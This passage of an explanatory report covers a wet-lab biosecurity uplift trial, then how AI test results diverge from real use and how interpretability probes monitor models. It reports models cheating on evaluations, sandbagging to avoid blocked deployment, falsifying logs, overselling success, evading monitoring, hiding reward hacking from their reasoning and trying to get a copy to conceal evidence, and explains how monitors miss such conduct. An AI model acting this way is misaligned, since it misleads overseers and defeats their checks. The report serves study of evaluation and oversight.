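| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture alone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | not reported |
| A typical laboratory task, modelled | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

AI produced no detectable gain in the main outcome. The cell culture result fell just short of statistical significance, although the AI group did significantly better among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after the trial to pool evidence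 from all the tasks. It suggests a modest benefit, but the interval includes no benefit.

### Why the results differ

Some of the gap probably comes from skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also started from the idea that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

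Some participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, which is evidence against this explanation.

A reanalysis of the trial points to a third cause, bad advice from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. It concentrated on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 before doing any laboratory work. According to the original coding, 56 people had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.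 The notebooks showed that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right fragments and a suitable method.

The success rate for the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, compared with 21% under the original coding. This is an upper estimate, because people who chose badly might also have failed at the bench, and those who chose well may have been more able to begin with. Still, the higher rate weakens the view that the need for laboratory skill was the only protection against misuse. A high score on written virology questions also did not guarantee good advice on a problem that participants could have solved entirely on a computer.

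### What a null result leaves open

The trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference. The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

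A small trial also can't measure rare successes well. Even if nobody in a group of 77 had completed the work, the true success rate could still have been nearly 4%. If thousands of people were trying to make a pathogen, a 4% success rate would mean far too many of them succeeded.

The participants were also novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial did not resemble a determined attempt at misuse, in which people could work together, study in the evenings and continue for a year.

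In other ways the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous project, so the nine people who completed the core tasks did not show that they could make a virus on their own. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says that, in general, a successful trial supports a claim about one intervention, one outcome and one setting. Extending that claim takes further evidence, and the same should hold for a trial that finds no effect.

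Another limitation is the age of the models, since no completed laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published by early December 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes the team had identified, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift, meaning a larger improvement in what people can do with AI. That forecast is reasonable, but better advice would help novices only if they understood it and could carry it out.

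Computer and planning exercises give some reason to expect change. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including two trials from 2024 that found no significant uplift and a later one that reported a 2.53-fold gain with Claude Opus 4. The tasks and participants differed, so the results don't show a clean trend.

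The laboratory trial is still informative. It was the largest of its kind, and its pooled estimate suggests that an average gain of more than about 2.6 times per task is unlikely for novices with those models. The result surprised most of the specialists who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. Even a much larger gain might not raise the final risk in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a collective judgement, but it reflects how much else has to happen between a successful experiment and an epidemic.

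### Small rates and large numbers

For everyday harms, the missing quantity is often simply the number of uses. Suppose that 0.01% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and that it has a billion conversations a day with one relevant answer in each:

1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000 harmful answers a day

In a pilot of 10,000 conversations, the same rate would produce about one harmful answer, but there is a 37% chance that it would produce none, and the team might then report a perfect result. A pilot of that size with no harmful answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, or 300,000 harmful answers a day after launch. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million conversations without a harmful answer. These calculations assume that the pilot's users and questions resemble those after launch, and that the model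 behaves in use as it did in the test.

A system with a lower rate of harmful answers can still give more of them in total if it is used more. A system with a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% and a million conversations a day gives 1,000 harmful answers. One with a rate of 0.01% and a billion conversations a day gives 100,000, although each user is safer with it. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use should look at the rate, while a public health agency should look at the total. Rismani and colleagues found little guidance on what value of a measure should lead to a change in design or deployment. A single cut-off for every system would make little sense when use varies this much.

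The total only counts answers, so estimating deaths or financial losses from it takes more information. For a biological attack, the number of conversations is also a poor measure of exposure. A billion requests for cooking recipes add nothing to the risk, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much the system would help them.

### What benchmarks are good for

Once a benchmark exists, a developer can quickly run it on every new model, and outsiders can repeat the test. Developers can't run an eight-week trial with human participants before every release. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

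Benchmarks are most useful for ruling out a danger. If a model cannot answer the questions that a laboratory task raises, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through that task. This holds only if the test covers the necessary knowledge and the testers have drawn out the model's best performance. A high score can show that the model has the knowledge, and it may indicate what users will manage later. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so people had not yet learned to get the most from the models.

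Danger has become harder to rule out as scores have risen. One of the trial's co-authors describes this change in an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies could once offer reassurance by pointing to models that did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, but models now beat experts on most of these tests.

According to the same account, benchmarks are not always much cheaper than laboratory trials. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million, but another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million, and such tests tend to become too easy for models within months. Staffing was a larger obstacle to the trial than money, since it took four people more than a year.

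Researchers at the University of Virginia have a $3.4 million grant to study how closely benchmark scores track real laboratory capability, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. The METR proposal is to run laboratory trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and use the results to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. This depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its scores suggested, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

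## Does a system behave in use as it did in the test?

Laboratory trials can show whether a benchmark measures the right skill. But anyone who relies on a test result also assumes that the model did the task as set and would act the same way outside the test. In 2026, developers and outside testers found cases where one or the other assumption was false.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To find it, METR estimates how long a person would need for each of a set of software tasks, records which ones the model completes, and fits a curve to the results. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that the figure is not the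 time a model can keep running. A model might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person eight hours.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would mark its work. The estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these runs:

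| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose that in ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops the four cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The choice of rule therefore greatly changes the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

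None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure suits a buyer who wants honest work, but it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for exploiting flaws in the test. Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

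METR considered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research. METR concluded that it could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI placed it below the lower "High" threshold as well.

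This was sensible, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs from it, which is also when direct measurement would be most useful. METR also relied on OpenAI for some of the evidence and needed its approval to publish the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Evaluation awareness

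A model can cheat without considering whether it is in a test. Evaluation awareness is a separate problem, in which a model recognises that it is being tested or what the test is for. Sometimes the model writes this in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer, but it may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. This takes considerable skill, but the score is supposed to measure skill in web research.

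Evaluation awareness can also grow without anyone training for it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied OpenAI's o3 model at several points during a period of reinforcement learning, in which the model earned rewards for completing tasks and had not yet had any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over that period, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests.

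Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that are outside the task's scenario. They suspect it is useful in many kinds of training, because a model that works out how a task is graded can earn more reward. Metagaming could also lead an assessor to underestimate what a model can do. In one test, they told o3 that a score above a certain level would block its deployment. The version from late in reinforcement learning deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8%.

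A model can also recognise a test but misunderstand it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that identifies an alignment test about dangerous instructions, then wrongly concludes that it will earn a reward for following them.

### When models do worse in the test

An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that AI agents (models that carry out work in several steps) behaved better in production, meaning real use, than in safety evaluations, which is the opposite of what people usually worry about. The study compared agents' success rates in the two settings on long tasks in which the agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond.

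Hsu and Arnesen compared each evaluation with production decisions that tested a similar distinction, because agents in production do such varied work that comparing a test with all of it would reveal little. For example, a test of whether an agent respects a restriction should be compared with real cases in which an agent encountered one, even if one task involved a database and the other a website.

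All six models in the study succeeded less often in evaluation than in comparable production situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the evaluation. This pattern alone is weak evidence about the cause, because there were only six models and they may have differed in other ways. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment that varied what the agent was told. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one both changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

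If an agent guesses wrongly about what is being tested, the result could be misleading. Suppose an agent finds a note in a folder warning it not to delete certain files. In ordinary work, it would probably leave the files alone. But if it infers that it is being tested on whether outsiders can mislead it with planted messages, it may conclude that it should ignore the note. The tester would then record a failure to respect warnings, although the agent was trying to pass a different test.

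The experiment is good evidence that how a model interprets the objective affects its test score. It is weaker evidence of how much this explains the gap between test and use, because the gap also depends on how closely the test situations match real ones. If warnings are plainer in real use than in the tests, agents would do better in production even if their reasoning never involved evaluation. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that safety scores always overstate how safe a system is in use.

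### When models do better in the test

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

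| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four fifths. Someone who saw only the runs with the line would think that Fable 5.2 had almost stopped cheating on this task.

The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The runs were expensive, so peralice tested only the change that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, on a single task the model was already known to cheat on. The sentence is also much blunter than anything a model would normally see. The post's original title called the model paranoid, and peralice changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts about that description.

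The result does not necessarily conflict with the OpenAI study. The added line states that the model is in a benchmark and that the benchmark measures behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective. Hsu and Arnesen found that information about the objective mattered much more than knowing only that an evaluation was under way. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the two results conflict. It does rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that real misbehaviour is always twice the tested rate, because awareness of being tested can raise or lower a score.

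### Goodhart's law

Any gap between test and use matters more once a developer starts trying to improve the score. A measure tends to stop tracking its target when people optimise for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart noted in the 1970s that statistical relationships in the economy tended to break down once governments used them for control.

There are usually several ways to raise a score, and only some of them improve what the score is meant to measure. Suppose a developer builds a test with 100 planted opportunities to cheat and trains a model until it takes none of them. The model may have learned to work honestly, in which case it should also behave well elsewhere. Or it may have learned to recognise planted opportunities and avoid only those. Before the training, the test might have been a fair guide to how often the model cheated in general. Afterwards,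 the model would get a perfect score in either case, so the test can't show which one happened, and more training on the same test won't help.

Some of peralice's other results fit this pattern. On a set of honeypot tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, with almost no cheating outside two of the tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark task that had accidental flaws, by moving work outside the part of the program that the benchmark timed and tailoring its solution to the test data. In some honeypot runs, it reported using numbers that differed from those in its code. peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly stopped taking the more recognisable kind of shortcut. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained the model on similar honeypots,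 because a model could also learn to spot them in other ways.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, though, and optimising for a test sometimes improves the behaviour being tested. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, and turned the failures into new evaluations. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on those evaluations also led to safer behaviour in production. Tests based on real failures probably leave less room for a model to improve its score without improving its behaviour. OpenAI also recommends that tests match real tasks in length and variety, since a short test can't show what an agent does after hours of work.

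### Why fewer detected cases can mean two things

Suppose a developer finds that detected misbehaviour has fallen from 8% of an agent's tasks to 2%. The detected rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases that the developer catches:

detected rate = true rate × share caught

If the developer used to catch 80% of cases, the old detected rate of 8% meant a true rate of 10%. The new detected rate of 2% could mean that the true rate has fallen to 2.5% and the developer still catches 80%. It could also mean that the true rate is still 10% and the developer now catches only 20%, because the agent has become better at hiding what it does. The developer can't tell which has happened from the detected rate alone.

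Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran into this problem with o3. In one test, the model records readings that exceed a limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Its instructions strongly emphasise a goal that gives it a reason to do so. Late in reinforcement learning, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of samples and metagamed in 54.9%. The released model misbehaved in 0.7% and metagamed in 2.7%. The later training may have taught o3 to act well for good reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on ways to tell which. In another test, with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

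They also describe how ordinary safety work could select for concealment. A developer catches an agent misbehaving, turns the case into a test and improves the model until it passes. Misbehaviour that nobody caught never becomes a test, so the process puts no direct pressure on it. After many rounds, most of the remaining misbehaviour could be the kind that the developer's methods miss.

METR drew a similar lesson from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose fairly open cheating it found somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, so METR argued that the company would probably detect more serious tendencies too. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This argument assumes that serious misbehaviour is about as visible as cheating on a software task, which is uncertain. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported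 to METR already involved the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

Evidence of evaluation awareness is ambiguous in the same way. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This could mean that the newer model is worse at recognising tests, which would make its results more trustworthy, or that it recognises them just as often but no longer mentions it, which would make them less trustworthy.

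It would be wrong to treat every improvement as a sign of deceit, because then no evidence could count in a model's favour. A developer needs separate evidence about the share of misbehaviour its monitoring catches. It can instruct agents to misbehave and count how many the monitoring detects, though an agent following instructions may be easier to catch than one with its own reasons to hide. A developer can also avoid penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, so that the model has less reason to conceal its reasoning. METR credits OpenAI with doing this. Measurements of a model's internal activity may also help, since they don't depend on what the model writes.

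### Realistic tests and real use

If models can recognise artificial tests, one remedy is to make the tests more realistic. Traditional evaluations also tend to focus on situations where someone has already seen a problem, according to OpenAI. Its alternative, deployment simulation, uses recent data from real use to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compares predicted rates of misbehaviour with those seen after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate. It was also more accurate than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases where the researchers could compare them. Models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in the simulation as in production.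 The counts are small, but checking a forecast against the outcome is a much better way to test an evaluation than judging whether it looks realistic. The method relies on past use, so it may miss harms that arise when people start using a more capable model for new kinds of work.

Another remedy is to measure behaviour in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions with programming agents. An AI judge looked for two behaviours, using written rules that the researchers had refined by hand. One was overselling success, as when an agent said it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one it could not get to work. The other was weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent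 or had serious consequences.

| Source of sessions | Severe overselling | Severe evasion of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public collection | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own work | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The two rows show that there is no single rate for "real use". The rate depends on the users, the tasks and the mix of models. A company whose programmers work like Transluce's would get a misleading forecast from the public data, and vice versa. Zhang warns against using the figures to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. One model may look worse only because people gave it harder jobs. A controlled test avoids this by giving every model the same task, so sampling from real use can't fully replace controlled tests.

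A further obstacle, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that outside evaluators generally can't see the most informative evidence, because users' conversations are private and developers usually can't share them. Public collections such as SWE-chat fill part of the gap. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) described another approach, in which Transluce staff would work inside OpenAI for six weeks and review how well the company's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. An outsider who could see only the fixed tests would miss much of that evidence.

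Developers could also report the gap between test and use alongside the score. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to track it. Anthropic has published figures on how common evaluation awareness is. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that this leaves out whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, which is what a reader most needs to know. The objection is fair, because a model could recognise every test and still be trustworthy if it acted the same way regardless, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance.

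A useful report would give the rate in the test, the rate in comparable real situations and the uncertainty in both. For a new model, the real-world rate does not exist before release, so a developer has to assume that the gap between the two rates is the same as for an earlier model, or estimate it by simulation. But peralice's results for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggest that the effect of awareness can change sharply from one version to the next. Some gaps may also be impossible to measure. For example, a test of whether an agent would copy itself out of a developer's servers may have no comparable cases in real use, which would leave the developer with only the test result.

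## What can measurements of a system's internal workings tell us?

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds, can record and sometimes change what the network computes as it produces an answer. This could help where behavioural tests are weakest, such as when a model detects that it is being tested or its output omits the reasons for its answer. Researchers mainly use probes, learned features, and scores for the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

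### Probes for deception

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, known as activations. A linear probe turns one such list into a score:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w contains a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A standard statistical procedure finds the w and b that best separate the examples labelled honest from those labelled deceptive. Researchers choose a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also produces more false alarms.

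Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025). They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using simple material such as true statements paired with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including the model concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety test. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence against deception.

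Later work supports that caution. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on the same Llama model and built similar ones for two Chinese models. The best layer to read was the 47th in one and the 20th in the other, so a probe must be refitted for each model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes built with the 2025 study's default prompts did poorly on a wider range of deceptive text. A probe can learn accidental features of its training examples, and a model's internal activity may differ between inventing a fact and leaving something out.

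*AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on AI agents under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But the probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 56.8% at 2%. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that produce too many false alarms for any operator to use. An operator most needs to know how many deceptive runs the probe catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate, which a developer who reports only the AUROC leaves out.

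The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the recorded runs. The probe therefore measured how GLM-4.7-Flash represents deceptive-looking text. That may be useful for monitoring, but it is not evidence about Gemini's internal workings.

The most ambitious successor is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. It avoids the question of intent by looking only for false statements that the model itself treats as false. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain such a statement. The evidence is in the transcript itself, as when a tool reports one result and the model gives the user another. The largest probe is a small neural network that reads six layers of the model at once.

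To monitor an agent, the researchers insert a question after each step, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. They compare the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". In 14 simulated scenarios, where some agents had been told to carry out a hidden side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. The best AI monitor that read the agents' actions, but not their reasoning, reached 0.977 and cost far more to run.

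Another of their experiments gives a stronger reason to look inside a model. They took two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though one of them does have it. Nobody could tell the lie from the true denial by the words alone, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold chosen beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the true denials. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting, so a poor result from one probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

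However, nearly all the training examples are artificial, and only 5.5% contain written reasoning. In a second set of simulated tasks, with longer runs, general questions produced too many false alarms, so the team had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. An operator who doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect can't ask such a specific question.

### What an alarm means when deception is rare

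Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, 100 are deceptive and 999,900 are honest. The probe flags 95 of the first group and 9,999 of the second:

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.0094

About 1 alarm in 106 is correct. The probe is the same one that sounded impressive a moment ago, but honest answers are so common that even a small share of them swamps the real cases. How far an operator can trust an alarm depends heavily on how common deception is:

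| Deceptive answers | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |

A probe can therefore work well in an investigation but badly as a general alarm. The rows near the top of the table may apply to an investigator who already suspects a set of transcripts. A company that screens every conversation is probably closer to the bottom rows, and it would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,500 for half its alarms to be correct.

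The alarms can still be useful if an inexpensive check sorts them first. In the example, the probe reduces a million answers to about 10,000, which the company could pass to a slower, more careful check. If that check also caught 95% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because an unusual but honest answer may trigger both detectors.

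The overall alarm rate would make a poor risk score, though. With no deception at all, the probe would flag 1.00% of answers. With 1 deceptive answer in 10,000 it would flag 1.01%, and with 10 in 10,000 it would flag 1.09%. If the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%, the overall rate couldn't distinguish these three cases. A model could also score worse than another just because its users discuss crime novels.

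### Features that researchers can read and suppress

Unlike probes, learned features do not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. In the usual method, researchers train a second network to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They then look at the texts in which an item is most active and give it a name, such as "refusal". To test the name, they can reduce or increase the item's contribution while the model is running and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

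Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions written by the researchers. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the model's internal activity and found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature, and together these reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

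This matters for capability scores because an assessor who saw only the 48.1% might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. A user who got round the refusal could have obtained it. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing and the answers changed with it. But it covers one narrow behaviour in an old model, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

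The names remain interpretations. A feature called "refusal" may also respond to other things, and the dictionary only approximates the original network, so it misses some of what the model computes. Researchers disagree about whether a dictionary is necessary. The usual reason for using one is that networks seem to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence for this, and that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers could name the model's own parts directly, which would make the names easier to check.

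### Scores for written reasoning

Developers usually score a model's chain of thought by giving the text to another AI model, along with a description of the behaviour to look for, and asking for a rating, perhaps from 0 to 100. A rating above a threshold alerts a person or stops the agent. The model produces its reasoning as text, so the reasoning isn't strictly internal activity, but users often don't see it, and it may reveal a plan before the agent acts.

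The great advantage of written reasoning is that people can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in monitoring it, but warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as training methods change. A score for the reasoning is reliable only if the text reflects what drives the answer.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how training can break that connection. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high mark without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. By the end of training, terms associated with hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves were 26% more common.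 The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The effect on a risk score would have been perverse. Imagine a monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned and no others. It would have caught 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts really rose by 26%, the number caught would still have fallen by about 10%:

1.26 × 63.6 / 88.8 = 0.90

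Simply counting suspicious words would have shown an even larger improvement. This is an example of Goodhart's law affecting a measurement that developers had hoped to protect from it.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning. This is fair evidence that the penalty caused the change.

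A model may also be able to leave things out of its written reasoning when asked. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very highly on a benchmark of how well models control their written reasoning, higher than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. This ability makes a clean chain of thought less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model hides anything in ordinary use.

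Reasoning is also becoming less visible without any such pressure. 凤凰网科技 reported that in tests for the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out its working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

### What inside access adds to an audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much access to a model's weights and training data helps investigators. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated graders that developers use to train chatbots. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The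 three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

This is some of the best evidence that outsiders need more than chat access to a system, but it doesn't isolate the value of examining the system's internal workings. The successful teams combined learned features with behavioural tests and searches of the training data, and searching for suspicious documents is a much more ordinary method than interpretability, the study of how a network produces its outputs. Only one team was in the restricted condition, so skill or luck may also have affected the result.

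A newer method addresses the first of these doubts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents given these descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without access to the training data.

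The descriptions are easy to read, which is also a reason for care, because a fluent account of what a model was "thinking" could be partly wrong. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward a description for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases that a count of written remarks would have missed, because the model recognised that it was in an evaluation but did not write this down.

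Researchers can go further and suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic did this for its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document about the model's testing and safety. It found internal activity associated with the idea of being in a test and inhibited that activity during alignment tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of those tests, so its ordinary results had partly depended on recognising that it was being tested. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites this work as a case where simple changes to activations worked better than complex methods.

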